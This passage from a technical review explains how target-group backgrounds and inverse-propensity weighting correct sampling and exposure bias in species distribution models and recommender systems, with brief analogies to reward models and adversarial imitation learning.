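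For each factor, they drew sites until they had 200 presences, and kept the absences drawn along the way. They then trained two models with boosted regression trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees. One model used the presences and absences, and the other used the same 200 presences with 10,000 uniform background sites.

The model with absences stayed highly correlated with the true probabilities even when sampling was 100 times as intense in the south. The correlation for the model without absences fell quickly as the bias grew, and at a factor of 50 its map only weakly resembled the truth. Absences help because a rarely visited northern site still contributes presences and absences in the right proportion. Without absences, a lack of sightings in the north could mean few animals or few visits. Phillips and colleagues add that a factor of 50 may be mild, since real sampling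 intensity can vary by a factor of tens of thousands.

### The test on 226 species

The simulation measured the harm but didn't test the remedy. Phillips and colleagues tested the remedy on 226 real species from Ontario, Switzerland, New Zealand, South America and two parts of Australia. Elith and colleagues explain in *Presence-only and Presence-absence Data for Comparing Species Distribution Modeling Methods* that a working group had gathered the data to compare 16 modeling methods. The models learned from presence-only records and were tested against separate surveys, which had recorded both presence and absence at between 102 and 19,120 sites per species.

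Phillips and colleagues scored the models mainly by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen site where the species is present higher than a randomly chosen site where it is absent. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Because AUC depends only on the ranking of sites, it suits models that can't estimate absolute probabilities.

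| Method | AUC with uniform background | AUC with target-group background |
|---|---|---|
| Maxent | 0.7276 | 0.7569 |
| Boosted regression trees | 0.7275 | 0.7544 |
| Generalized additive models (regression with smooth curves) | 0.6993 | 0.7368 |
| Multivariate adaptive regression splines (regression with bent lines) | 0.6964 | 0.7260 |

A gain of 0.03 means the model correctly orders about three more pairs of sites in every hundred. This is small, but as large as the gap between the better and the worse methods. Generalized additive models with a target-group background did better than Maxent with a uniform one.

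The gain from the correction also varied widely among groups of species. Phillips and colleagues estimated the bias in each of ten groups by training Maxent to tell the group's records from random sites. If people had sampled the region evenly and the group lived everywhere, the AUC would be 0.5, no better than chance. It was 0.71 for plants in New South Wales and 0.95 for birds in Ontario, where most records come from the populous south. Groups with more bias gained more from the correction, with a rank correlation between estimated bias and gain of 0.75 to 0.90, depending on the modeling method.

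The species that gained most was the Golden-crowned Kinglet, a small songbird that lives across most of Ontario and favors old conifers. With a uniform background, Maxent's AUC was 0.34, worse than the 0.5 expected from random ranking. The map looked much like a map of sampling effort, with the highest scores in the south. With a target-group background, the AUC rose to 0.84, and for boosted regression trees it rose from 0.29 to 0.86. The corrected map excluded little except the southern tip of the province, the only part with mostly deciduous forest. It still erred in the far northeast, giving high scores where there is little evidence that the bird breeds.

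Phillips and colleagues considered whether something other than removing bias could explain these gains. In most groups the survey sites lay in the same kinds of places as the training records, so the new background may have helped partly by focusing each model on the conditions in the test. For the three regression methods, the gain correlated more strongly with the similarity between training and test sites than with the training bias. For Maxent, the gain correlated more strongly with the training bias, and they concluded that removing the bias was enough to explain it. With only ten groups, the small differences between these correlations are weak evidence for either explanation.

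They also checked whether the other species' records worked as hidden absences, since a site where people have recorded many birds but never a kinglet probably has no kinglets. If this explained the gains, removing the sites with kinglet records from the background should have improved the models further, but it made almost no difference.

Fouilloux (2026), in *Target-group background improves MaxEnt AUC*, has since reproduced the Maxent result using different software on the same data. Average AUC rose from 0.7163 to 0.7468, a gain of 0.0305, which is close to the original 0.0293. The test covered 225 species, leaving out one that had no variation in its survey data and so no defined AUC (*Reproduction of Phillips et al. 2009 Table 2*).

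| Region | Species | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 20 | +0.132 |
| Australian Wet Tropics | 40 | +0.045 |
| Switzerland | 30 | +0.039 |
| New South Wales | 53 | +0.018 |
| New Zealand | 52 | +0.014 |
| South America | 30 | −0.015 |

The 20 Ontario species account for almost two fifths of the total gain, and without them the average gain would be about 0.02. An ecologist with mildly biased data can therefore expect little from the method. In South America it made the results slightly worse, as it had for Maxent in 2009, although the 2009 loss was too small to distinguish from chance.

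### A test that rewards the bias

These gains could be detected only because the surveys had recorded true absences. Most ecologists have no such survey, so they set aside some of their sightings and check whether the model scores them above random sites. When Phillips and colleagues tested their Maxent models this way, comparing survey presences with random sites, the ranking reversed. The corrected models averaged an AUC of 0.7168 and the uncorrected ones 0.8201.

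For example, suppose two models are tested on the bird that lives equally near roads and inland. One wrongly scores every roadside site high and every inland site low, while the other correctly gives all sites the same score. Roadsides account for 90% of the sightings held out for testing, but only 50% of random sites. If ties count as half, the wrong model has an AUC of 0.70 and the correct one has 0.50.

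When true absences come from the same visits as the presences, the wrong model loses its advantage. Observers went to roadsides 90% of the time whether or not they found the bird, so 90% of the presences and 90% of the absences are near roads. Both models then have an AUC of 0.50, which is the right result for a bird with no preference.

Collecting more sightings won't solve this problem, since new sightings from the same observers have the same bias. Phillips and colleagues suspect that this problem explains why a method similar to theirs seemed to make models worse in an earlier study. Wightman (2025) therefore tested corrections for about 700 Canadian land vertebrates against two independent sources, checklists and range maps, and found that correcting for bias improved the models on both. A developer who chooses between reward models by how well they predict held-out copies has the same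 problem as an ecologist without a survey, and may reject the better model.

### When the whole group prefers roads

The records of a target group show where people went only if the group is equally common everywhere. Suppose the other birds are twice as common near roads as inland, perhaps because many like hedges and gardens. If observers make nine roadside visits for every inland visit, they will file 18 roadside records for every inland one.

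| | Near roads | Inland | Apparent preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sightings of the bird | 90 | 10 | |
| Records of other birds | 1,800 | 100 | |
| Sightings per record of another bird | 0.05 | 0.10 | 2 to 1 for inland |

The bird still has no preference, but the corrected model shows it as twice as common inland. More records won't reveal the mistake, because the group's records would look the same if observers made eighteen roadside visits for every inland visit and the group had no preference. In that case, the bird's inland preference would be real. Effort and the group's own preferences cannot be separated using such data.

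Botella, Joly and colleagues (2020), in *Bias in presence-only niche models related to sampling effort and species niches*, worked out what the estimate approaches with unlimited data under each kind of background. Let a(x) be the combined density of all the species in the group under conditions x. With a uniform background, the estimate approaches the species' density multiplied by effort. With the group's records as background, it approaches the species' density divided by a(x). Effort then cancels out, however uneven it was, and the only remaining error comes from the group, which adds none if a(x) is constant.

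Botella and colleagues illustrated this with simulations along a single environmental gradient from −5 to 5. Each of four virtual species had a bell-shaped distribution. Two were typical, with an optimum at −1, and two were marginal, with an optimum at −4. Each pair had a specialist with a standard deviation of 0.6 and a generalist with a standard deviation of 1.5. The simulations combined these species with five patterns of effort and three target groups, all centered on 0 but with different spreads. Each sample had 20,000 points so that any error would come from bias rather than chance.

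When observer effort was concentrated around 0, using a uniform background led to a large error for the marginal generalist. The formula puts the estimated optimum at −1.2, where the species is rare, instead of at −4. With a nearly flat target group as background, the estimate matched the true curve almost perfectly.

Less even groups caused errors of their own. When both densities are bell-shaped, dividing one by the other has a simple result. The estimated curve satisfies

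1/(estimated spread)² = 1/(species' spread)² − 1/(group's spread)²,

where spread means standard deviation, and its peak moves away from the center of the group. Applying this to the two species with a true optimum of −1 gives the following estimates.

| Species | Group's spread | Estimated optimum | Estimated spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist (spread 0.6) | 2 | −1.1 | 0.63 |
| Specialist (spread 0.6) | 1 | −1.6 | 0.75 |
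| Generalist (spread 1.5) | 2 | −2.3 | 2.3 |
| Generalist (spread 1.5) | 1 | None | None |

In the last row the group is more concentrated than the species, so the right side of the equation is negative. This turns the curve upside down, making it lowest near the middle of the gradient and highest at the ends. Botella and colleagues describe the species as expelled from the conditions that the group prefers. Estimates are worse for marginal species. For the generalist at −4 and a group with a spread of 2, the calculated peak lies far outside the gradient, so the estimate keeps rising to the edge.

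Botella and colleagues recommend choosing a group of species that together are abundant across the widest possible range of conditions. The group should include generalists and preferably the species under study, because including that species guarantees some background records wherever it occurs. They advise against the method for a species that also occurs in conditions where the rest of the group is scarce. An ecologist can't fully check whether a group meets these criteria without knowing where the other species live, although planned surveys would help where they exist.

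### How much overcorrection happens in practice

A simulated gradient shows which errors are possible but not how large they are on real maps. Ranc, Santini and colleagues (2016), in *Performance tradeoffs in target-group bias correction for species distribution models*, came closer to measuring their size by building 92 virtual mammals from the ranges of real ones around the Mediterranean. They divided the species into bats, small mammals and large mammals, and derived each group's pattern of observer effort from the density of real records. Because they had created the species, they knew the true distributions and could score each model's map from 0 to 1 by how much it overlapped with them.

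| Sightings | Background | Average overlap with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Uniform | 0.92 |
| Biased | Uniform | 0.82 |
| Biased | Matched to the true effort | 0.90 |
| Biased | Target group | 0.87 |

Biased sampling reduced overlap by 0.10. Using the target group's records as background recovered half of that loss. Correcting with the true sampling effort recovered 0.08, although the difference between the two corrections wasn't statistically significant.

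The benefit depended on the species. Models of widespread mammals were most affected by the bias and improved most with the correction, while models of some narrow-ranging mammals got worse. For the small mammals as a group, the uncorrected models were better than those with a target-group background. Ranc and colleagues attribute this partly to uneven species richness, the number of species that live in a place. Equal effort produces more records where there are more species, so the method treats a species-rich area as a heavily visited one.

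The errors also changed direction. Without correction, the predicted probabilities for bats were typically about a third of the true ones. With a target group, they were about 1.7 times the true ones, and the excess was largest in areas with little sampling. The correction doesn't account for all of this excess, because models fitted to unbiased sightings also overestimated bats, by a factor of about 1.5. For small mammals, predictions went from 0.9 times the true values without correction to 2.2 times with it. Which error matters more depends on how the map is used, since overestimates may send a survey team to forests where the species is absent, and underestimates may leave out a place that needs protection.

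Real species records rarely come with a measure of how much people searched, but Britain's Hoverfly Recording Scheme, which collects records from experts and volunteers, also counts the visits to each square kilometer. Barber, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Target-group backgrounds prove effective at correcting sampling bias in Maxent models*, used the scheme's data from 1983 to 2002 for 58 species with more than 1,000 records each. They treated the map corrected with the visit counts as the standard and compared it with maps from four methods that don't use those counts.

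One method used the records of all hoverflies as a target group. Another restricted the background to within 10 kilometers of a sighting, and the remaining two drew more background from places with a dense population or a short travel time to a city. Because the standard was only an estimate, Barber and colleagues repeated the comparison with 50 virtual species, whose true distributions were known. They sampled these species using the hoverfly recorders' actual pattern of visits, so the bias was realistic.

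Without correction, the maps mostly showed where the recorders had been. High scores clustered around London and other English cities, and nearly all of Scotland scored low, even for virtual species that were common there. All four methods improved on this. The target group came closest to the standard in both overlap and the position of the range's center, and it was the only method whose maps looked right. Correcting for population or travel time often made little visible difference.

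Barber and colleagues also converted each map to presence and absence with a cutoff of 0.5 and counted the squares that each method wrongly gained or lost. The target-group maps lost the fewest squares but gained the most, mainly in the far north, where few people record hoverflies. This agrees with the Mediterranean results, and Barber and colleagues likewise name species richness as a possible cause. They consider the false gains minor compared with what the other methods missed. That seems fair for this scheme, in which the same people record all the hoverflies, but an ecologist who pools records from unrelated sources would have less reason to expect the false gains to be minor.

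### Observers with different habits

Even within one group, the people who record a rare owl may not be the people who record sparrows. In the database of bird records used in the Czech study *Species-observer link and kernel density estimation of background points* (2025), the 100 most active people had filed more than 60% of the records, while half of all observers had filed no more than three each. A background built from all bird records mostly reflects the habits of those 100, even if they never record the species in question.

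The study's alternative maps each observer's effort separately using kernel density estimation, which replaces each record with a small smooth hill and adds up the hills to form a continuous surface. It then weights each map by that observer's share of the records of the species under study and draws the background from the sum of the weighted maps. People who never report the species therefore have no influence on the background.

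The researchers tested this on 108 species, using survey squares where experienced observers had recorded both presence and absence. With a regression model, the average AUC was 0.658 for a uniform background and 0.672 for a target group. Smoothing the group's records raised it to 0.688, and weighting by observer raised it to 0.710. The observer-weighted background was significantly better than the uniform one for 91 species and significantly worse for 12. The plain target group was significantly better than the uniform background for 64 species and significantly worse for 37.

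Part of the improvement comes from tuning. The researchers tried 36 combinations of settings for the observer-weighted method and picked the best one for each species by its AUC on the same survey they used for the final comparison, so the best scores are partly due to luck. No single setting was best for most species, so an ecologist without a survey wouldn't know which to choose. The result is still good evidence that observers' habits matter, but the gain in ordinary use is probably smaller than 0.05.

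### Maps of where most species live

Conservation planners often want to know which places have the most species, and they can estimate this by adding up maps of individual species. Fouilloux (2026), in *Target-group background does not restore GBIF richness hotspots*, tested whether better species maps give a better total. The study covered the breeding birds of Spain and Portugal, using records from the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, a public database. Fouilloux fitted a Maxent model for each species with records in at least 20 grid cells, added up the scores and marked the top 5% of cells as hotspots. The standard for comparison was a set of range maps experts had drawn for the European Union.

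| Source of the hotspots | Mismatch, museum records | Mismatch, all records |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected records | 93.7% | 86.6% |
| Models with uniform background | 93.7% | 94.3% |
| Models with target-group background | 97.2% | 100% |

All the methods did badly, and the correction made the results worse. With all records, the corrected models placed no hotspot where the experts' maps had one. The same software had reproduced the 2009 gains, so a programming error is an unlikely cause. Fouilloux concludes that models of individual species can't repair a bias in where people looked.

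Botella and colleagues' formula suggests a more specific reason. According to *Replication*, the plan for the test, the background cells came from the pooled records of all birds, in proportion to the number of records in each cell. Each species' estimate therefore approaches its own density divided by the combined density of all birds. If all the estimates were on a common scale, they would add up to the same total in every cell, because the species' densities sum to the combined density. Maxent scales each species separately, so the actual map of totals has peaks, but they need not fall where birds are most diverse.

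A target-group background can show where one species is common relative to the others, but it removes any pattern the whole group shares. For the same reason, a developer who compared copies with all other positive reactions could learn which answers people are unusually likely to copy, but not which answers they like most overall.

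## Recommender logs: clicks, exposure and items never shown

Recommender systems choose which films, songs or products to show each user, and most of them learn from clicks, purchases or viewing times. Their logs are presence-only data, like museum records, but the system largely decides which items its users see. In the same notation, x is a pair of a user and an item, w = 1 if the user wants the item, and e(x) is the chance that a user who wants the item comes across it and clicks.

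### Silence as a weak no

In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), Hu, Koren and Volinsky described a recommender for television programs that learned only from what people had watched. They recognized that people miss programs for many reasons besides dislike, but they couldn't leave out the unwatched programs, because the model would then have had only positives to learn from.

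They therefore labeled every watched program 1 and every unwatched program 0. Each unwatched program has a weight of 1, and each watched program has a weight of 1 + 40r, where r is the number of times the person watched it, so one full viewing has a weight of 41 and half a viewing has a weight of 21. The model uses matrix factorization: it represents each user and each program by a short list of numbers and combines the two lists into a score. Training adjusts the numbers to reduce the weighted squared error between scores and labels over all user-program pairs.

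With these weights, not watching a program counts as weak evidence of dislike, and equally weak for every program. If the model could fit each score freely and a share q of similar viewers watched a program once, the best score would be 41q/(1 + 40q), which rises with q. The model therefore ranks programs by the share of similar viewers who watch them, which is p(x) · e(x). If 60% of viewers would want a program, its score is 0.72 when one in ten of them comes across it and 0.20 when one in a hundred does.

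Bayesian personalized ranking, a method from 2009, learns from pairs of items instead. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, point out that a model flexible enough to fit labels of 1 for clicked items and 0 for the rest exactly would score every unclicked item 0, so it couldn't rank the items it might recommend. They assume that a user prefers each clicked item to each unclicked one, but nothing about the order within either group. The model converts the difference between a clicked item's score and an unclicked item's score into a probability that the user prefers the clicked one, and training raises that probability.

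Rendle and colleagues note that this is close to maximizing AUC with the unclicked items as the negatives. The ecologists' roadside bird example showed that this measure rewards a model for learning where observers go. Suppose half of all users want film A and 40% of them come across it, while 80% want film B but only 5% of them do. Then 20% of users click on A and 4% click on B. If the clicks are independent, 19.2% of users click only on A and 3.2% click only on B, so six out of every seven comparisons between the films favor A.

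### Estimating who saw what

An exposure model tries to work out which silences carry information. The one in *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*, known as ExpoMF, alternates between two steps. It first estimates the chance that the user saw each unclicked item, and then refits the users' preferences with each silence weighted by that chance. If exposure doesn't depend on whether the user wants the item, the chance is

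P(a = 1 | y = 0, x) = e(x) · (1 − p(x)) / (1 − p(x) · e(x)).

Suppose half of all users come across a film, and those who want it click. If a user with a 90% chance of wanting the film didn't click, there is a 9% chance that they saw it. For a user with a 10% chance of wanting it, that rises to 47%. A missing click is therefore weak evidence of dislike when the model already predicts that the user will like the film. This is sensible if the prediction is right, but if it is wrong, the model gives little weight to the evidence that would correct it.

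*Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, by Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues, raises a different objection. Items that many people see get more weight in training, so the model fits them well at the expense of rarely seen items. Even if all the exposure estimates were correct, the expected loss for each pair would be e(x) times what it would be if the developer knew w. The best score for a pair on its own would still be right, but the model uses the same list of numbers for a user or item in every pair that includes it. It therefore can't fit every pair exactly, and it favors the items people see most.

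### Counting one click as ten

Saito and colleagues begin with the loss that a developer would minimize if w were known. Let L1 be the penalty for the model's score if the user wants the item and L0 the penalty if not. The ideal loss for x is p(x) · L1 + (1 − p(x)) · L0. Since the log contains y and not w, they use

loss(x) = (y/e(x)) · L1 + (1 − y/e(x)) · L0.

This is called inverse-propensity weighting, because it divides each positive record by its propensity. The proof that it is unbiased takes two lines:

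E[y/e(x)] = p(x) · e(x)/e(x) = p(x)

E[loss(x)] = p(x) · L1 + (1 − p(x)) · L0

The average is the ideal loss, whatever score the model gives. The proof requires e(x) to be correct and above zero for every pair.

If e(x) is 0.1, an unclicked item contributes L0, so it counts as one negative. A clicked item contributes 10 · L1 − 9 · L0, so it counts as ten positives and minus nine negatives. In the chatbot example, the 60 copied answers count as 600 positives and minus 540 negatives, and the 940 silent answers count as 940 negatives. The total is 600 positives and 400 negatives, which matches the numbers of answers that users did and didn't want. The minus 540 cancels the 540 wanted answers that were counted as negatives because nobody copied them.

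These totals are right on average, but they depend heavily on a few records. Saito and colleagues show that the variance of each pair's contribution is

p(x) · (1/e(x) − p(x)) · (L1 − L0)².

When p(x) is 0.6, the coefficient of the squared term is 0.24 if every wanted item leaves a record, 5.6 if one in ten does and about 60 if one in a hundred does. With e = 0.1, a developer would therefore need about 24 times as many records as with complete data to estimate the loss equally well.

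The negative weights also cause a problem during training. With squared error, the loss for a single clicked pair is lowest at a score of 10, on a scale where 1 means certainly wanted. With the logarithmic loss common in classifiers, no score is best, because the loss falls without limit as the score approaches 1. A flexible model can therefore keep lowering the loss by memorizing the clicks.

### Ways to reduce the variance

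The simplest remedy is clipping, which sets a floor under e(x). With a floor of 0.1, a click on an item with e(x) = 0.01 counts as 10 positives instead of 100. This reduces the variance but makes the item look a tenth as desirable as it is. Saito and colleagues choose the floor by testing values between 0.01 and 0.1.

Inverse-propensity weighting also works on pairs of items, but the variance is higher because it depends on the product of two propensities. The usual fix is to cut off large negative losses, which brings some bias back. *Unbiased Pairwise Learning from Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems* (Ren, Tang and colleagues, 2023) avoids negative losses by using only pairs with one clicked and one unclicked item. It weights each pair by 1/e(x) for the clicked item times the chance that the user doesn't want the unclicked one. In the chatbot example, that chance is 0.43 for every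 silent answer. The calculation requires an estimate of p(x), which comes from a model trained with Saito's loss.

*Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses a softmax loss, under which all the items compete for a fixed total probability. Each click still has a weight of 1/e(x), but L0 is zero, so clicks no longer add negatively weighted negative examples. Doubling e(x) for every item would not change which scores minimize the loss, so the developer needs only relative propensities. But the scores show only relative preferences, as with the ecologists' maps.

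They also smooth the propensities by mixing each one with the average. For example, suppose the average is 0.05 and two items have propensities of 0.9 and 0.01, so clicks on them have weights of 1.1 and 100. An equal mixture changes the weights to 2.1 and 33. Training begins with the average alone and gradually shifts toward the individual values, so the model learns general patterns of taste before it starts to correct for exposure.

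### Popularity as a measure of exposure

A click log doesn't contain the propensity e(x), so developers usually estimate it from popularity. Saito and colleagues divide an item's clicks by those of the most-clicked item and take the square root. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) describes raising popularity to some power as the common choice, and says that setting propensities well remains a major challenge.

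An item may be popular because many people saw it or because most people who saw it liked it. Clicks are proportional to p(x) · e(x), so dividing by popularity removes the effect of quality along with that of exposure. The table shows this effect for three films.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users who want it | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| True e(x) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
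| Click rate | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Click rate divided by square root of relative popularity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Click rate divided by relative popularity | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Dividing by popularity itself makes all three films look equally good, which hides the true difference between A and B. The square root keeps some of that difference, but C still comes last even though users want it as much as A. With any power below 1, the items' average scores stay in the same order as their raw click rates. The correction can still improve recommendations for individual users, because it gives more weight to a user's clicks on obscure items, which are better evidence of that user's particular taste.

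Estimating exposure from popularity also ignores differences among users. Saito and colleagues acknowledge that heavy users of a service see more items. *Unbiased Collaborative Filtering with Fair Sampling* (2025) models exposure as rising with a user's interest in the item, which seems realistic, since recommenders try to show people what they will like. Zhu and colleagues add that popularity tends to underestimate exposure for rare items, which people may also find through friends or by exploring.

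The errors can grow over time. *Unbiased Recommender Systems with Implicit Feedback* (Islam, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which items with more clicks are promoted more and so get still more clicks. An item's popularity then partly reflects how much earlier versions of the recommender promoted it.

People click more on items near the top of a ranked list. Islam proposes correcting for this with two models, without estimating e(x). The first predicts each item's rank from its features. The second predicts clicks, and its inputs include the difference between the item's actual and predicted rank, so it can account for placement that the features don't explain. This method produced better rankings than existing corrections on three benchmark datasets and one from industry.

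### Tests with items shown at random

Clicks held out from the log can't show whether a correction works, and neither can held-out sightings of a species. The best tests ask users to rate items the system picked at random. Popular and obscure items then have the same chance of selection, and the ratings include dislikes as well as likes. This is like a planned field survey, in which ecologists choose sites without regard to where they expect to find the species and record absences as well as presences.

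*Post-hoc Popularity Bias Correction in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2025) describes three datasets of this kind. In Yahoo! R3, 15,400 users gave more than 300,000 ratings to songs they chose, and 5,400 users also rated 10 songs picked at random. The random songs came from a catalog of 1,000, according to *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* (2026). In Coat, 290 shoppers each rated 24 coats they chose and 16 picked at random. KuaiRec has no random selection but achieves much the same because almost all of its 1,411 users watched all 3,327 short videos.

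Saito and colleagues first tested their method on film data with simulated clicks, so that they knew e(x) exactly. Weighting beat the uncorrected model at every level of exposure bias, but variance kept the advantage small when the bias was severe. They then used Yahoo! R3, treating ratings of 4 or 5 as positives and popularity as the propensity. Their method scored 20.4% higher than ExpoMF on their main measure, DCG@5, which gives credit for each liked song in a model's top five and more credit for higher places. The method also did better on most measures for the less popular half of the songs, but ExpoMF was better at picking a single top song from that half.

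Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison with 50 runs of each method and added pairwise ones. The scores are again DCG@5.

| Method | Corrects for exposure | Yahoo! R3 | Coat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted matrix factorization (Hu and colleagues) | No | 0.0964 | 0.1242 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting (Saito and colleagues) | Yes | 0.0989 | 0.1247 |
| Bayesian personalized ranking | No | 0.1042 | 0.1213 |
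| Pairwise inverse-propensity weighting | Yes | 0.1075 | 0.1274 |
| Method of Ren and colleagues | Yes | 0.1101 | 0.1289 |

On Yahoo! R3, Saito's weighting improved on the 2008 method by less than 3%, while Bayesian personalized ranking improved on it by 8% without any correction. The best corrected method added another 6%, or 11% for songs with fewer than 100 clicks. The pairwise weighting needed its cutoff for negative losses. Without the cutoff, it is unbiased in theory but scored 0.1039, slightly below the uncorrected ranking, because the added variance offset the benefit of removing the bias.

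Ren and colleagues also ran a seven-day experiment on a content recommender at Tencent, in which their method replaced the uncorrected ranking model that supplied about 30% of the items on display. Time spent in the app rose by 0.7%, displays of rare items rose by 1.3%, and displays of the most popular items fell by 2.4%. The experiment shows that the method works at scale, although time spent is another indirect measure of what people want.

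Results from 2025 show more clearly how much depends on the propensities. *Post-hoc Popularity Bias Correction in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering* starts from LightGCN, a network that builds each user's representation from the items they clicked on, and each item's representation from the users who clicked on it. The new method leaves the trained network unchanged and estimates how much each click reflects the item's general appeal rather than the user's own taste. It uses these estimates to find a "popularity direction" in each representation, then subtracts the component along that direction. The table gives Recall@20, the share of the items a user liked that appear in the model's top 20.

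| Method | Coat | Yahoo! R3 | KuaiRec |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.1572 | 0.1403 | 0.0055 |
| Inverse-propensity weighting | 0.2296 | 0.1309 | 0.0010 |
| Popularity direction removed | 0.2407 | 0.1505 | 0.0988 |

Inverse-propensity weighting improved recall by 46% on Coat but reduced it on KuaiRec and Yahoo! R3. The new method did best on all three datasets, and Islam, who developed it, reports gains for both popular and niche items. The eighteenfold gain on KuaiRec is less impressive than it looks because the uncorrected model did no better than a random ranking of the 3,327 videos, which would have a recall of about 0.006. The 7% gain on Yahoo! R3 is probably closer to what a developer can expect.

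Zhu and colleagues provide the broadest recent comparison. The figures below are Recall@10 for matrix factorization with their softmax loss.

| Dataset | No correction | Inverse-propensity weighting | With clipping | With gradual smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 0.0631 | 0.0661 | 0.0738 | 0.0807 |
| Google Local | 0.1293 | 0.1300 | 0.1393 | 0.1441 |
| Gowalla | 0.1062 | 0.1095 | 0.1214 | 0.1288 |
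| Yelp | 0.0255 | 0.0259 | 0.0311 | 0.0359 |
| MovieLens | 0.1132 | 0.0817 | 0.1023 | 0.1287 |
| Netflix | 0.0937 | 0.0641 | 0.0897 | 0.1118 |

Plain weighting barely helped on four datasets and reduced recall by about 30% on the other two. Smoothing helped on all six. But these test sets come from ordinary logs, which the researchers resampled so that items appear about equally often. This is meant to imitate random exposure but does so imperfectly, because better-liked items would still collect more clicks if a system showed items at random. A balanced test set removes that difference, so it favors models that leave out any quality on which users agree.

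Randomizing exposure in a test also does not reduce bias in the training data. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) tests predictions on KuaiRand, a dataset from a video service that inserted random videos into users' feeds. The test pairs come from those insertions, but the models' inputs, past click rates and viewing histories, come from the ordinary recommended feed. The paper's headline data are cleaner because the news site Upworthy assigned headlines to readers at random and kept the article and image the same, so a difference in clicks between two headlines reflects only the wording.

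### Other users' clicks as a background sample

Many large recommenders are trained to distinguish the items a user clicked on from a sample of other items, called negatives. The negatives that take the least computation are the items that other users in the same training batch clicked on, because the program has already processed them. Popular items appear among these "in-batch" negatives more often, in proportion to their clicks.

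Ecologists would recognize this as a target-group background, with the user in the place of the species, items in the place of sites, and other users' clicks in the place of other species' records. The same algebra applies:

1. One user's clicks fall on an item in proportion to p(x) · e(x).
2. All users' clicks fall on it in proportion to m · e(x), where m is the average of p(x) over users.
3. A model trained to tell the user's clicks from the negatives learns the ratio of these two quantities, p(x)/m.

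Exposure cancels out if it is the same for all users. *Contrastive Learning for Debiased Candidate Generation in Large-Scale Recommender Systems* (2020) reaches a matching result with a different method, proving that contrastive training approximates inverse-propensity weighting if each negative is sampled with probability equal to its propensity.

Preferences shared by the whole group also cancel, as they did for the birds. Suppose 80% of all users want film A and 20% want film B. For a user with typical tastes, p(x)/m is 1 for both films, so the model doesn't rank A above B. If another user has an 80% chance of wanting A and a 40% chance of wanting B, the ratios are 1 and 2, so the model recommends B even though the user would probably prefer A.

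Engineers often regard the penalty on popular items as a flaw and remove it. *Correcting the LogQ Correction* (Khrylchenko, Baikalov and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard fix, which companies such as Google, Pinterest and ByteDance use. During training, the fix subtracts ln Q(x) from each item's score, where Q(x) is the chance of drawing the item as a negative. If the program draws one item a hundred times as often as another, each draw of the first item then gets a hundredth of the weight of a draw of the second. This approximates a comparison with the whole catalog, which is equivalent to a uniform background, so the model goes back to estimating p(x) · e(x).

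Khrylchenko and colleagues found an error in this correction. It treats the clicked item as if it were drawn at random like the negatives, although the clicked item is always present. Their version leaves the clicked item out of the sum over sampled items and gives less weight to examples the model already gets right. It consistently improved results. They also applied it to a music service with more than 300 billion recorded interactions, training with 8,192 in-batch negatives and 8,192 drawn uniformly from the catalog. Their goal was to predict which tracks people would play the next day. Keeping the effect of exposure makes sense for that goal because people can only play what they come across.

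*Lessons Learned Addressing Dataset Bias in Model-Based Candidate Generation at Twitter* (2021) describes how Twitter's engineers tried to recommend less popular items without losing much engagement. They wanted less popular items partly because simpler programs already supplied the popular ones. They drew negatives in proportion to popularity, then used weights to partly undo the effect. Measured performance improved as they gave popular items more weight.

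A partial correction is reasonable if popularity reflects both exposure and quality, but the right amount depends on how much each contributes. Clicks alone aren't enough to determine this, for the same reason that bird records weren't enough to separate visits from the preferences of the whole group. Ratings of randomly chosen items provide the missing information because they measure m directly.

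### Items with no exposure at all

None of these corrections can recover preferences for an item that the system never showed. Inverse-propensity weighting compensates for rare exposure by giving more weight to the few clicks that occur, but an item that was never shown has no clicks. Since y is always 0, the item contributes L0 for every user, as if the developer knew that nobody wanted it. An ecologist who used a matched background would have no data from an unvisited peak, whereas this loss treats the missing data as negatives.

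Popularity-based negatives avoid that mistake, because an item without clicks never appears in training as a positive or a negative. The model then extrapolates the item's score entirely from features it shares with other items, such as a film's director.

This problem arises constantly for reward models, because almost every answer a policy writes is new. An answer that appears once has no popularity from which to estimate e(x), so the developer would have to predict e(x) from features such as the type of question. Wang and colleagues attempt something similar by estimating preference and propensity together. If the policy begins to write a kind of answer that no user has seen, even a perfect model of past copying provides no evidence about whether people want it.

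## Robots learning from demonstrations and unlabeled attempts

A robot in training produces its own unlabeled data. Suppose a person guides a robot arm through 100 successful lifts of a block, and the arm then makes thousands of attempts by itself. The demonstrations are known positives, but nobody has marked which attempts succeeded. In the same notation, x is an attempt or a single camera image from one, and w = 1 if x shows the task going well. The share of attempts with w = 1 is π, which changes during training as the robot improves.

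### A classifier whose score is the reward

It is hard to write a program that recognizes from camera images whether a robot has stacked one block on another. Ho and Ermon avoided the need for one in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016). Their method, adversarial imitation, trains a policy and a classifier together by repeating three steps:

1. The policy makes some attempts.
2. The classifier gets slightly better at telling these attempts from the demonstrations.
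3. The policy gets slightly better at making attempts that the classifier takes for demonstrations.

Ideally, training continues until the classifier can't tell the policy's behavior from the expert's. Ho and Ermon tested adversarial imitation on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, making a humanoid walk, a policy that copied the expert's actions never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while adversarial imitation matched the expert with every number of demonstrations they tried.

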